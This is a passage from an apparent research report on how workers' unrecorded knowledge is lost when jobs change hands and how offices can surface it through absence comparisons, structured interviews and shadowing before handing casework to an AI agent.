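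The interviews in Northern Ireland are more informative about what gets lost. Parents told McFadden and colleagues that a change of worker delayed plans they had already agreed and reopened finished assessments. Other participants described inaccurate records and lost "life-story work", in which a social worker helps a child put together an account of their past. Unrecorded knowledge disappeared in these cases much as the argument would lead us to expect, but interviews can't show how often this happens or how much it affects the children's later lives.

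Heart surgery allows the reverse comparison, of the same person in different workplaces, because many cardiac surgeons operate at more than one hospital within the same few weeks. A surgeon's patients at a given hospital are more likely to survive if the surgeon has recently done more operations there, while extra operations at other hospitals make no significant difference. Part of the surgeon's skill therefore seems to depend on knowing a particular team and its routines, and on the team knowing the surgeon. A later study of more than 540,000 bypass operations, summarised in CTSNet's *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*, found that, after adjusting for patients' risks, survival was better when the surgeon worked at only one centre. This is weaker evidence, because surgeons who work at one centre may differ in other ways from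 those who work at several.

### Sick leave as a natural test

Sudden illness gives a cleaner comparison than resignation or a long stay in care, because people's cases rarely make them seriously ill. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) used absences to study BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. Its small loans had almost no collateral, and loan officers relied heavily on what they learned by visiting and talking to clients. New clients went to whichever officer was free at their branch and usually stayed with that officer.

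Drexler and Schoar followed 187,000 clients and 480 officers from 2006 to 2008. For each client, they compared the months when the officer was away with the other months, and adjusted for changes that affected all clients. In an average month, a client had a 5.98% chance of getting a new loan and a 4.04% chance of missing a payment. The table shows how many percentage points each probability changed during an officer's absence or after an officer's departure.

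| Why the officer was away | Number of cases | New loan | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | 43 | −1.19 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 34 | −1.03 | +0.76 |
| Resignation | 15 | Almost no change | +1.16 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | +0.92 |

Loan officers who resign normally give a few weeks' notice and have a reputation to protect in a small industry, while those who fall seriously ill usually can't brief anyone. Lending held up after resignations, which suggests that a proper briefing can pass on much of what the bank needs to know. Officers going on maternity leave had months to prepare, and their clients applied for more loans just before the leave began, so some of the later drop in lending may reflect borrowing that had already happened.

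Missed payments rose even after resignations. A briefing can tell the new officer which clients are reliable, but clients may feel less obliged to pay somebody they have never met. No briefing could prevent such a loss of standing. However, defaults did not rise in these cases, and the problem may have been temporary.

Three other results from the bank help to show whether lending fell because the sick officer's knowledge was missing. When an officer fell ill, clients became more likely to borrow from other banks, so other lenders evidently thought many of them were sound. The fall in new loans was less than half as large for bigger borrowers and for those with good credit scores, about whom the bank had better information on file. Both results fit the idea that officers knew things the files lacked. The third fits less well, because an officer's illness had no larger effect on clients who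 had been with that officer longer, whom one would expect the officer to know better.

Drexler and Schoar also considered whether officers had been lending to friends, in which case their absence would have helped the bank. They could not rule this out completely. But if favouritism were common, lending to clients already in default would also have fallen when officers left for other reasons, and it fell only after dismissals. Dismissals are a poor test in any case, because defaults were already rising in the month before the bank dismissed an officer, and some of these officers had probably been renewing bad loans to hide them.

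Schiprowski studied a job closer to the benefits caseworker's. Her data covered 379,358 unemployed people in Switzerland and their 2,250 caseworkers. She inferred unplanned absences from runs of days on which none of a caseworker's scheduled meetings took place. Losing one meeting to such an absence kept a person unemployed about 12 days longer, an increase of 5%. When she compared each caseworker only with themselves at other times, neither the clients' characteristics nor the caseworker's workload predicted when absences would happen.

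The effect varies widely around this average, depending on which caseworker is absent. Schiprowski ranked caseworkers within each office by how quickly their clients left unemployment when the caseworker had not been away. When a caseworker in the lower half was absent, clients lost nothing overall, apparently because having a better colleague step in made up for the missed meetings. When the absent caseworker was in the upper half, a lost meeting lengthened unemployment by 13%. Two jobs with identical duties can therefore depend to very different degrees on who holds them, so an estimate for one caseworker should not be applied to the whole office.

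Some of the Swiss effect must come from missed contact rather than missing knowledge, since colleagues replaced only about half of the lost meetings. Contact alone can matter a good deal. In Schoar's *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India*, a randomised experiment with small-business borrowers, regular phone calls improved repayment whether the same manager always called or the calls came from any member of a small team. An AI agent could easily make regular calls, but borrowers might not respond to software the same way.

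### Using an office's own absences

An office with a few years of personnel and case data can run a small version of this test before it brings in an agent. It lists the periods when a stand-in covered someone's caseload, and why. It picks results that the stand-in can't easily influence, such as case closures reversed on appeal, or clients who reapplied successfully soon after losing a benefit. It then compares how those results changed in the absent worker's caseload with how they changed in her colleagues' caseloads over the same weeks.

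For example, suppose the caseworker is ill for two months, during which 800 of her renewals fall due. Wrongful closures rise from 2% to 6% of her renewals, and from 2% to 3% of her colleagues'. Subtracting her colleagues' increase from hers leaves three percentage points attributed to her absence, or 24 wrongful closures. A single absence is weak evidence, because a large employer in her district may have shut in the same month, so the office should combine as many absences as it can find.

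The analysis should also separate absences by reason. Sudden illness shows what happens without a handover, while resignations and planned leave show how much a handover helps. If results hold up after resignations but not during illness, the missing knowledge is probably something people can explain, and interviewing the incumbent is likely to help. Dismissals are best left out, as they were at the Chilean bank, and transfers need care because managers may move people because of how their cases are going.

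Several things can distort the result. A colleague covering two caseloads may make mistakes from haste rather than ignorance, which exaggerates the job's dependence on the caseworker. The extra work can also worsen results in the caseloads used for comparison, which hides that dependence. Schiprowski found that when more caseworkers in an office were away, clients of those still at work had fewer meetings and stayed unemployed longer. A stand-in may put difficult cases aside until the caseworker returns, or ring her at home to ask about them, and either would make the job look less dependent on her than it is. People also tend to take holidays when work is quiet. If the fruit packer loses his benefit and never complains, his case won't appear among the errors.

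Even a well-run test compares one member of the office with another. The stand-in already knows that the office accepts photographs of tenancy agreements, and can ask the person at the next desk about anything unfamiliar. The housing officer may also do the same things for the stand-in as he does for the caseworker. An agent would start without any of this. If the test finds no loss, the caseworker's colleagues could cover for her, but they may have relied on knowledge that none of them has written down.

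## Asking staff: interviews and task analysis

Comparing results during a caseworker's absences can show that her caseload suffers without her, but not what she knows that her stand-in doesn't. Interviewers can ask her, but a general request to explain her job tends to produce little, even if she wants to help, because people who have done a job for years describe it in much less detail than a newcomer needs.

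### Why a list of steps misses the judgment

If a manager asks the benefits caseworker how she handles a renewal, she will probably say that she opens the form, checks the payslips, confirms the rent, works out the amount and sends the letter. All of this is true, but it is already in the manual. "Checks the payslips" covers both reading payslips that arrived on time, which takes half a minute, and deciding whether to close the fruit packer's case or hold it open when the payslips haven't arrived. A job description has even less detail and might say only that she "verifies income in line with policy".

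A list of steps leaves out why she does one thing rather than another, including what she noticed, what she expected to happen next and which options she rejected. She may no longer be aware of some of this, because practice has made it automatic. Other things seem too obvious or too specific to mention. If the question is about renewals in general, for example, she has no reason to think of one man's employer.

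*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of structured interview and observation methods for drawing out the judgments behind skilled work. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) covers 80 studies that used it to understand how clinicians make decisions. Of these, 73 used interviews and 27 used observation. Two of the interview methods suit a handover particularly well.

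### Applied cognitive task analysis

Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published applied cognitive task analysis in 1998, after two years of work funded by the US Navy. They wanted course designers and software designers to be able to use it without a background in psychology. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* explains the method's four stages and gives the wording of the questions.

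The first stage is a *task diagram*. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps, a limit that stops her from going into detail too early. The interviewer then asks which steps need difficult judgment and spends the rest of the time on those. The caseworker might choose verifying income and confirming rent, and leave out the calculation because software does it. But she will choose what feels hard to her, and newcomers may get wrong a step she finds easy. Someone who joined the office last year can help check her choice.

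In the second stage, the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer works through eight prompts. Each prompt covers something that experienced people tend to do better than beginners, and the interviewer asks for a real example. The table shows six of the prompts, adapted to the caseworker.

| What experienced people do | Question for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| See where a situation is heading | When did you last open a renewal and know at once how it would go wrong? |
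| Notice what others miss | Has something in an ordinary-looking file ever jumped out at you? What was it? |
| Work efficiently without cutting corners | What do you do to save time that isn't in the manual? |
| Improvise | When did you last get a proof in a way the manual doesn't mention? |
| Spot departures from the normal pattern | Has a client's silence ever worried you? Why that client? |
| Know when to distrust equipment | When was the income database wrong, and how could you tell? |

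After each example, the interviewer asks the employee what she noticed, what she did about it and what mistake a less experienced person might have made. The last question is especially useful before a handover, because her answer is a prediction of what the agent will get wrong.

The third stage is a *simulation interview*. The interviewer presents a difficult case in instalments and stops after each one to ask the employee what she thinks is going on, what she would do and what she is basing that on. For example, the first instalment might be that a renewal form arrives without payslips, the second that by the twelfth of the month there are still none and the client isn't answering his phone, and the third that it is now the fifteenth. Militello and Hutton found that the simulation didn't have to be realistic as long as it was challenging, so a case on paper is enough. They advise using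 an existing scenario, since writing a good one takes a lot of work.

An office's closed cases provide plenty of scenarios, but the interviewer shouldn't disguise them too thoroughly. The interviewer can change the client's name but should keep the employer's. If the fruit packer's employer becomes "a local firm", the caseworker can show how she generally thinks about late payslips, but she can't say that this employer is late every harvest.

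Giving the same case to several people also helps. Experienced colleagues may disagree about it for good reasons, and comparing their answers with a beginner's shows what experience adds.

The last stage combines all the interviews in a *cognitive demands table*, which makes common themes and contradictions easier to see. Militello and Hutton tell users to choose columns that suit their purpose. For a handover, one column should list what the agent would need.

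| Difficult judgment | What she goes on | Likely mistake | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to wait for late payslips | Which employers issue them late, and when | Closing the case on the fifteenth | A list of those employers, and permission to hold a case open |
| How to confirm rent when the landlord refuses | Which housing officer can look it up, and that he will do it for her | Sending a request to the ordinary queue | An agreement with the council, since a name alone won't be enough |
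| Whether a caller is in trouble | Long pauses, or a voice in the background | Noting the answers and moving on | The sound of the call, or a person to take it |

Militello and Hutton tested the method by teaching it to graduate students, who interviewed fire commanders and naval specialists in electronic warfare and then revised training courses in both fields. Experienced instructors judged the revisions. The test is good evidence that beginners can learn the method, but instructors' opinions of a course are only indirect evidence of how well trainees will do the job.

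### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, while studying how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. A worker chooses one difficult case she has handled, and the interviewer takes her through it several times, asking for something different each time. Suppose the caseworker chooses the case of the woman whose landlord refused to confirm her rent.

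The interviewer might ask the employee for "a renewal that came close to going wrong, and that a newcomer would probably have lost". On the first pass, she tells the story without interruption. She will probably keep it short, saying that the landlord wouldn't sign anything, so she got the figure from the council and made the deadline.

In the second pass, the interviewer builds a timeline by repeating the story back with dates for her to correct. She wrote to the landlord on the third, he refused on the ninth, and she rang the council on the tenth. Gaps in the story often show up at this stage. Here, the interviewer can ask why she wrote to the landlord first if she could have rung the council on the third. Perhaps she saves the housing officer for cases where nothing else has worked. She didn't mention this the first time, and it may be partly why he still helps her.

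On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each decision and asks about it in detail:

- What did you know at that moment, and what were you worried about?
- What else could you have done, and why didn't you?
- Whom did you ring, and why that person?
- What did you say to him?
- Would he have done it for one of your colleagues?
- Has he ever said no?

Asking whom she rang can reveal several kinds of unrecorded knowledge at once. If she says her contact can see the council's rent records, someone can put that on file. If she says he knows she doesn't waste his time, the case depended on her standing with him, and the organisation will need to make some arrangement with the council before she leaves.

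In the last pass, the interviewer asks her what would have been different if he had been on holiday, if his figure had been much lower than the one on the form, or if the request had come by email from an AI agent. Her answers show how far the approach that worked here would apply to other cases.

Commoncog calls the critical decision method extremely time-consuming and difficult to learn. Militello's *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) presents applied cognitive task analysis, the simpler method, as an attempt to spare practitioners a long apprenticeship. An office could reasonably use applied cognitive task analysis for most of the job and keep the critical decision method for a few high-stakes cases.

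People remember dramatic cases, and the caseworker may not think of the fruit packer's case as difficult, because she has known for years how to handle it. The interviewer should therefore pick some cases from the files, such as renewals that stayed open past the deadline or contain a note like "confirmed by phone". The methods also work on routine events, which were the subject of 64 of the 80 studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed.

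People asked to explain an old decision may also invent a sensible reason without realising it. It helps to have the file open during the interview and to check their explanations where possible. If an interviewee says that an employer is late with payslips every harvest, the date stamps on old payslips should confirm it.

### How much experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much expert surgeons omit when they teach. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They also interviewed three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, drew up a reference list of 46 steps, and compared transcripts of the teaching with the list.

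| Type of step | Steps on the list | Share the experts left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the actions. A student who relied on what they said would have learned about half of what to do, very little about how to do it, and less than half of when to choose one course over another.

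The same three experts then gave interviews. On average, they covered 44% of the steps when they described the operation freely and 66% when the interviewer used structured prompts, which still left out a third of the steps. An office that interviews only one caseworker should also expect gaps, even if she answers every question honestly.

The teaching figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. A transcript doesn't capture what a teacher shows with their hands, and a teacher may skip what the students already know. However, the free descriptions in the interviews were hardly more complete than the teaching, in which the experts mentioned about 40% of all steps across the three types. The list of steps could also be incomplete, since it would omit any step that every surgeon forgot to mention.

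Repetition has made this evidence look stronger than it is. Swaby and colleagues write that experts may leave out up to 70% of the components and decisions in a task, but the research they cite for this general claim is on teaching the same operation, and the figure comes from three people. Experts probably do omit a lot, including many of the decisions, but the 70% figure is too weakly supported to plan a handover around.

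Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon's 2013 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, provides broader evidence that the interviews produce something useful. It combined studies that compared training built on these methods with other training, and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given this training would do better than about 80% of those given other training. The advantage varied considerably with the method and the setting. Militello also reports that training based on interviews about real cases at a children's hospital improved both doctors' recognition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and their patients' outcomes.

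### What changes in an office

Surgeons largely agree on the steps of a cricothyrotomy, and the operation is much the same on every patient, so researchers can calculate what share of the steps an expert left out when describing it. There is no agreed list of what a caseworker needs to know to handle a benefits caseload, so an interviewer who has collected 30 useful facts from her can't tell whether she knows 35 or 300.

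Interviews with surgeons also aim to recover a skill that applies to the next patient. Questions about a procedure are unlikely to remind someone of separate facts about particular people, such as when the fruit packer's employer issues payslips.

The simplest solution is for the interviewer to go through the caseload name by name, asking what a stranger with only the file would get wrong about each client. If the caseworker's clients renew every six months, 400 renewals a month means about 2,400 clients. At 30 seconds each, this takes 20 hours. That is a lot of interviewing, but repairing a few dozen wrongful closures would take much longer. Most of the answers will be "nothing", so the office could start with clients whose cases ran late, needed phone calls or led to a complaint, then add a random sample of the rest to see how much that selection misses.

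The interviewer can do the same for outside contacts, going through the numbers the caseworker rings most often and asking what each person does for her and whether they would do it for someone else. The interviewer should also ask the contacts themselves, since the caseworker may be wrong about why the housing officer helps her.

The training studies also taught people, who can fill a gap in a course by asking or watching a colleague. An AI agent working from the interview notes may not be able to do that, so an omission that would do little harm in training could cause the same mistake every month. However, an agent can search notes on all 2,400 clients whenever it opens a case, so it might work well with more material than a trainee could absorb.

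### AI systems that do the asking

Interviewing takes time and skill, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to AI. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a company's employees what the columns in a database table mean. It starts with the names of the table and its columns, and the company's organisation chart. It approaches junior staff first to save their managers' time. After each answer, it rewrites its description of the table, scores the description out of 10, lists what is missing and decides whether to continue with the same person. If someone mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent moves that colleague to the top of its list.

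The test consisted of 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, played both the agent and the staff. In each simulation, one employee knew the whole table at the start. A program then spread pieces of it to others the way an infection spreads, so most people knew only fragments, which the agent had to put together.

The agent's final description mentioned every column in 94.9% of the simulations, which is less impressive given that it had the column names from the start. An AI model that graded the descriptions against the original gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. More encouragingly, the agent often managed without the best-informed person. In the companies with 200 employees, it reached that person in only 14% of simulations, yet it scored its own descriptions only slightly lower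 than in small companies. An office whose expert has left may therefore still be able to recover some of what the expert knew from several colleagues.

Each simulated employee had its knowledge in writing and no reason to withhold it. The simulations therefore tested how well an agent can find undocumented facts among willing colleagues, and they have little bearing on trained recognition or on facts that staff withhold. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the system with real staff at Kunumi, the company that funded the work. They say documentation has improved but give no figures.

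*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a platform that combines work records with interviews of the people who produced them. The platform breaks each past case into context, cues, judgment, action, boundaries and outcome. If one of these is missing, somebody looks for it in the records or asks the practitioner. One participant mediates disputes over workplace injuries, a job that has much in common with benefits casework. The boundaries in this mediator's cases include when a dispute must go to arbitration or court, which a record of successful settlements might never show. The platform also keeps conflicting accounts separate and preserves attempts that failed before something worked.

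The evaluation used material from 20 practitioners in different fields, picked at random from the platform's users. Their 1,576 files yielded 23,024 records of experience. Three versions of an AI agent then answered 177 professional questions.

| What the agent could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| The AI model's general knowledge | 70.63 |
| The model and a search of the original files | 79.75 |
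| The model and the platform's processed records | 89.58 |

For a handover, the second row is the right baseline, because any agent that takes over a job will be able to search its files. Processing the material added almost 10 points to that baseline, slightly more than file access had added. But the evaluation did not test processed files without interviews, so the gain could come largely from organising existing records better. The agents also answered questions instead of handling a caseload, where a missing fact about one client can matter more than a good general answer.

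AI interviewers may be most useful for asking short questions at the right moment. When the caseworker holds a renewal open past the fifteenth, software could ask her why while she still remembers, and save the answer with the case. Over six months, this would produce a list of the cases she held open and her reasons. A human interviewer would still be better for asking about the skipped checks and private favours, which she may not want to describe to a system that records everything she says.

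### When an interview may cost someone their job

Employers increasingly ask staff for this kind of knowledge. In Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026), Adika, a software executive, describes companies asking employees to put their expertise into a "company brain", a shared memory that would let AI agents work like well-trained employees. Tangermann reports in *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements* that workers in China have had to document their workflows in detail for agents that could take their jobs.

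Staff have reason to be suspicious. According to Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise* (2026), Meta told thousands of American employees in spring 2026 that it would record their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. In May it laid off 8,000 people, citing AI. Not mentioning job losses doesn't remove the suspicion. In HR Reporter's *Employees reacting to AI with 'knowledge hiding,' job insecurity*, the expert Schlotzhauer points out that employees see AI arriving in other workplaces and draw their own conclusions.

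News coverage in 2026 suggested that many workers were already withholding knowledge. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reported in September that people were keeping expertise from colleagues because they feared companies would use it to train AI. The "more than a third" in Fast Company's headline probably comes from a survey that was then a year old. HCAMag's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity* reports that 35% of workers in that survey said they were hoarding knowledge for fear of being replaced, and 38% were reluctant to train colleagues in their own areas of strength. The survey appears to be the one in Adaptavist's *'Quiet cracking' crisis*, for which the research company Attest questioned 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany in August 2025.

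The 35% is a rough guide at best. Adaptavist sells workplace collaboration technology, so it benefits from alarm about hoarded knowledge. The answers also don't show how much people held back, or whether it mattered. Reluctance to train colleagues may have more to do with rivalry than with AI.

An experiment gives better evidence that AI training itself makes people less willing to share what they know. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers one of two videos, chosen at random. Both demonstrated what AI can do in an office, but only one explained that employers can train such systems on records of their employees' work, so any difference between the groups should come from that explanation. Workers who heard it were less willing to document their work and more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring. Most participants had something to withhold,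 since more than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that went beyond their employer's documentation.

People don't always withhold what they say they would, but a later version of the study tested their behaviour with money at stake. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 971 participants could earn a $10 bonus by letting their past survey answers be used for AI training. Of those who had heard the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. However, survey answers are less personal than knowledge of one's job, and the participants were not facing a handover. A caseworker who expects to lose her post has a much stronger reason to refuse.

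She also has a reason to exaggerate. If she believes the office will keep her as long as the job depends on her, she may describe every case as delicate and every contact as a personal friend. An interviewer who worries only about what she leaves out could overestimate how much the job depends on her. Asking for specific cases helps, because the interviewer can check a claim about a named client against the file and ask a contact about a claim that involves them.

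### Getting candid answers

The Fast Company article proposes four remedies. Employers should explain what they are collecting and why, make credible commitments about people's jobs, keep experts on to check and correct the system, and share the gains with them. The proposals are sensible, but the article gives no evidence that staff tell more to employers who follow them.

Keeping the expert on is probably the most practical of the four. If the caseworker will spend the next year reviewing the agent's decisions, she keeps a job, and every fact she leaves out makes more work for her. Some of the agent's mistakes would also remind her of things she forgot to mention. But she has to believe the promise, and a written guarantee of a post for a fixed period is more convincing than a manager's assurance that nobody plans to cut staff.

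Cullen and colleagues asked the workers who had seen the explanation about possible policies, and 70% supported a right to sell their own work data individually. In the paper's economic model, this right stops workers from withholding knowledge but can leave them worse off, because one worker's knowledge partly replaces another's.

Suppose two caseworkers know most of the same things. Either one's knowledge is worth $10,000 to the office, and their combined knowledge is worth $12,000. Once one has sold, the other can add only $2,000, so the office can tell each of them that their knowledge will add only that much if the other sells first. If they negotiate together, they can withhold the full $12,000 worth. In the model, collective ownership leads workers to share everything and leaves both them and the employer better off than they would be without AI. The model ignores disagreements within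 the group, and nobody has yet shown that the arrangement works in a real office.

Some ways to get candid answers take little effort. The office can interview people who have retired or moved to another post, since they have less to lose by talking and may remember the job well. Loan officers who resigned from the Chilean bank seem to have briefed their successors properly. The interviewer should not be the caseworker's own manager, and the office should promise in advance not to punish anyone for describing a skipped check or an ignored rule. It should also let the caseworker pass on an instruction without the reason for it, to protect clients' confidences.

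If an organisation disguised the interviews as a review of training or an update to the manual, staff would discover the real purpose when the agent arrived. The disguise could work once, but the office would then need the same staff to help correct the agent's mistakes.

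## Watching staff: shadowing and observation

*Shadowing* means that an observer follows a worker through the working day. It can reveal what interviews miss, because even a caseworker who trusts the interviewer can describe only what she thinks of as work. Asked about her morning, she will list the renewals she decided. She probably won't mention warning a colleague that the scanner had dropped a page again, or saving a question until her manager was in a better mood. The observer would see both and could ask about them.

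### Work that nobody counts as work

The sociologist Anselm Strauss used the term *articulation work* for the effort of making separate tasks fit together. In the manual, checking income and confirming rent are separate tasks. It has no instruction to ring the housing officer before he goes on leave, although the renewal may fail if the caseworker doesn't.

Articulation work is often *invisible work*, which the people who benefit from it don't notice or count. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always judge it by indicators, such as a finished product. In a benefits office the usual indicator is a closed case, which looks much the same whether it took one phone call or nine.

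An episode from an accounts office in 1979 shows how a file can hide this effort. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, recorded a clerk and her supervisor dealing with an overdue bill. The official procedure was to match each invoice with the order and the delivery record, check the figures, pay, and file everything together. But the order was missing. Eight items had arrived, and the paid file had invoices for only two. The supplier said the overdue bill, which covered two more, was the last, so four items seemed to have arrived without a bill.

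The two searched the files together, talking as they went, until the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only a second page. The tax on it was too high for the items listed, so the lost first page must have covered the other four, and the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to ring the supplier and offer to pay the overdue bill in exchange for the missing page.

With that page in the file, the procedure would appear to have run smoothly. Suchman regards completing records afterwards as a normal part of the job, not as fakery. But a successor reading the file would learn nothing about the tax clue or the trade. The clerk might not have mentioned them in an interview either, because people tidy up events when they retell them. Suchman therefore taped the conversation as it happened.

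### Repeat prescriptions in four British practices

*Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2011) is probably the most detailed study of such work in an office routine. A repeat prescription lets a patient get more of a regular medicine without seeing the doctor. A receptionist checks the request against a list in the patient's electronic record and prints the prescription, and a doctor signs it. This looks like an obvious job to automate, and software already did part of it.

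Two researchers spent 395 hours in four general practices, about four months in each, and shadowed 107 people, 56 of them receptionists or administrators. They asked staff to explain their tasks while doing them. This let the researchers compare the written protocol, the routine as staff described it, and what staff actually did.

Staff described the routine so readily and consistently that the researchers could draw a neat flow chart from their accounts, and an interviewer might have stopped there. But receptionists treated more than half of the requests that the researchers watched as exceptions, usually because the drug, dose or date didn't match the list. (The study uses "exception" somewhat more broadly than this report does, since a protocol may settle such a request by sending it to a doctor.) The four practices (all names are invented) handled these requests differently.

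| Practice | What receptionists did with a problem request |
|---|---|
| Beech | Looked into it, often printed the prescription, and attached a slip that told the doctor what was unusual and sometimes suggested what to do |
| Clover | Sent it to the patient's usual doctor as an electronic message and waited for instructions |
| Dale | Used their own judgment, then put the prescription in the pile for signing, sometimes with a sticky note |
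| Elm | Tried to solve it alone, then attached a note asking "OK to give?" |

At Dale, a patient asked for tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that was on neither her current nor her past list. She had stapled an empty box to the request. The receptionist saw from the box that the hospital pharmacy had supplied the drug, and printed a prescription because she was sure the doctors would sign it. Dale also had a rule against taking requests by telephone. Staff regularly told patients about it, but still took calls from care homes and from elderly patients who wanted elastic stockings.

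Receptionists also relied on what they knew about the doctors. One doctor at Elm disliked signing prescriptions in the afternoon, so staff tried to get hers ready in the morning. At Beech, the software warned when a patient seemed to be using too much of a drug, and each receptionist told the researchers separately that she ignored the warning unless the figure exceeded 175%. Many receptionists kept notebooks of what they had learned. At Clover, a doctor had shortened a folder of staff notes into the official protocol, but the clerks kept using the folder.

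Doctors often knew little about this. The notes at Elm contained a simple question and left out the checks the receptionist had already made. Some receptionists believed doctors signed without looking properly, so they checked for themselves whether a patient on blood pressure drugs had a recent, acceptable reading. If a practice had asked only its doctors what an AI agent would need to do in this job, the doctors would probably have left out those checks.

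Swinglehurst and colleagues conclude that the hidden work helps to protect patients. This is plausible, but they did not count errors or compare patients' health, so the study can't show how much harm the receptionists prevented. The receptionists may also have caused some harm. When the software warned that a patient was taking too little of an antipsychotic drug, a receptionist at Elm typed "aware" and carried on. A Dr Avery warned in the trade magazine Management in Practice that doctors might sign an unusual prescription after a quick glance, and that sticky notes can fall off.

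The study is also weak evidence about how common exceptions are elsewhere, because the paper doesn't give the number of requests behind "more than half" and all four practices had agreed to let observers in. It does show that staff can sincerely describe a tidy routine while spending much of their time on cases that don't fit it.

### The same routine in eight more practices

*Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant and Guthrie, 2017) studied repeat prescribing in eight practices in Scotland and England, using 1,787 hours of observation and 62 interviews. Two of the practices each handled about 2,000 requests a week from poor neighbourhoods. In one, receptionists could issue only what a doctor had already authorised as a repeat. In the other, a "repeats secretary" changed quantities and doses with very little oversight, which the practice justified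 by her long experience of the patients and their drugs.

The doctors once agreed to double a nursing home patient's dose of a dementia drug, but the secretary delayed the change to keep the patient's monthly requests aligned. Someone reading the record later might see only an unexplained delay. An agent replacing her would need to know about the nursing home's monthly cycle, and the practice would need to decide whether to let anyone delay treatment for that reason.

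How much a job depends on unrecorded knowledge therefore also varies with how much an office lets its staff decide. Grant and Guthrie thought relying on receptionists' judgment was riskier, but they note that speed also protects patients, who need their medicine on time. They had no data on outcomes either. Direct observation is a poor way to get such data because serious mistakes are rare. Earlier research they cite found severe errors in 0.2% of prescription items, so an observer would have to watch about 500 items to expect one.

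*Spatio-temporal elements of articulation work in the achievement of repeat prescribing safety* (Grant, Mesman and Guthrie, 2016) applied Strauss's idea to the routine. Staff usually considered informal talk between receptionists and doctors more effective than formal channels such as protocols. Some of that talk has probably disappeared since. *Bugbears in the Waiting Room* (Pope, Driessen and colleagues, 2025), based on fieldwork between 2022 and 2024, describes how online requests and other digital systems have moved much reception work into back offices. A practice planning a handover today should therefore observe its own staff instead of relying on these percentages.

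### Child-welfare workers and an earlier kind of AI

Observers have also watched staff use AI, though the best-known example involves a much older kind of system than today's agents. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses government records to calculate a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later enter foster care, without reading case notes or asking questions.

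Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found that workers often judged the tool's score against what they knew about a family from other sources. In one case, the tool had counted a father's history against the family, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but a caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. Workers also discounted some high scores because they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.

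The researchers did not check whether the workers were right about these families, and the records can also contain things that workers miss. In *Better Together*, a 2025 field experiment in child protection, injury-related hospitalisations of children fell by 21% when staff had support from an algorithm, which helped them take in more information about families. An office should expect to find gaps in both its records and its workers' knowledge.

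Observation can also miss invisible work. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports eight months of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, where a researcher observed team meetings and interviewed staff. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) reports a computer analysis of 9,719 case notes on 310 families from the same agency. The notes described work that the fieldwork had not uncovered, such as arranging medical consent between birth parents and foster parents, and going to court with families to explain what was happening.

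Part of the reason may be where and when the observer looked. Someone who watches meetings won't see a caseworker driving a child to a visit. The fieldwork also ended in March 2020, so it missed the help staff gave parents with video calls during the pandemic. The agency trained its staff to write detailed narratives, and they spent about half their time on documentation. A benefits office whose staff write only "rent confirmed by phone" would learn much less from its notes, but it should still read them before sending in an observer.

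### A protocol for shadowing

The observer should choose days that differ in ways that matter to the job. In the invented benefits office with 400 renewals a month, these would include some ordinary days, a day when a key colleague is away, and the fourteenth to the sixteenth, when cases without payslips reach their deadline. On each day, the observer should watch cases in the order they come up, because picking interesting ones would make unrecorded knowledge look more common than it is.

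Swinglehurst's two observers had backgrounds in general practice and in history. A similar pairing would work well in a benefits office. Someone who knows the work can follow what is happening, while an outsider is more likely to ask about things insiders find too obvious to mention.

The observer logs each time the caseworker uses something outside the file, such as a memory, a phone call, a remark from the next desk or a page of her own notebook. The observer also logs cases where this doesn't happen, since the office can't calculate a rate without them. A log might look like this:

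| Case | What she used | Where it came from | Would the file alone have led to the same decision? | Kind |
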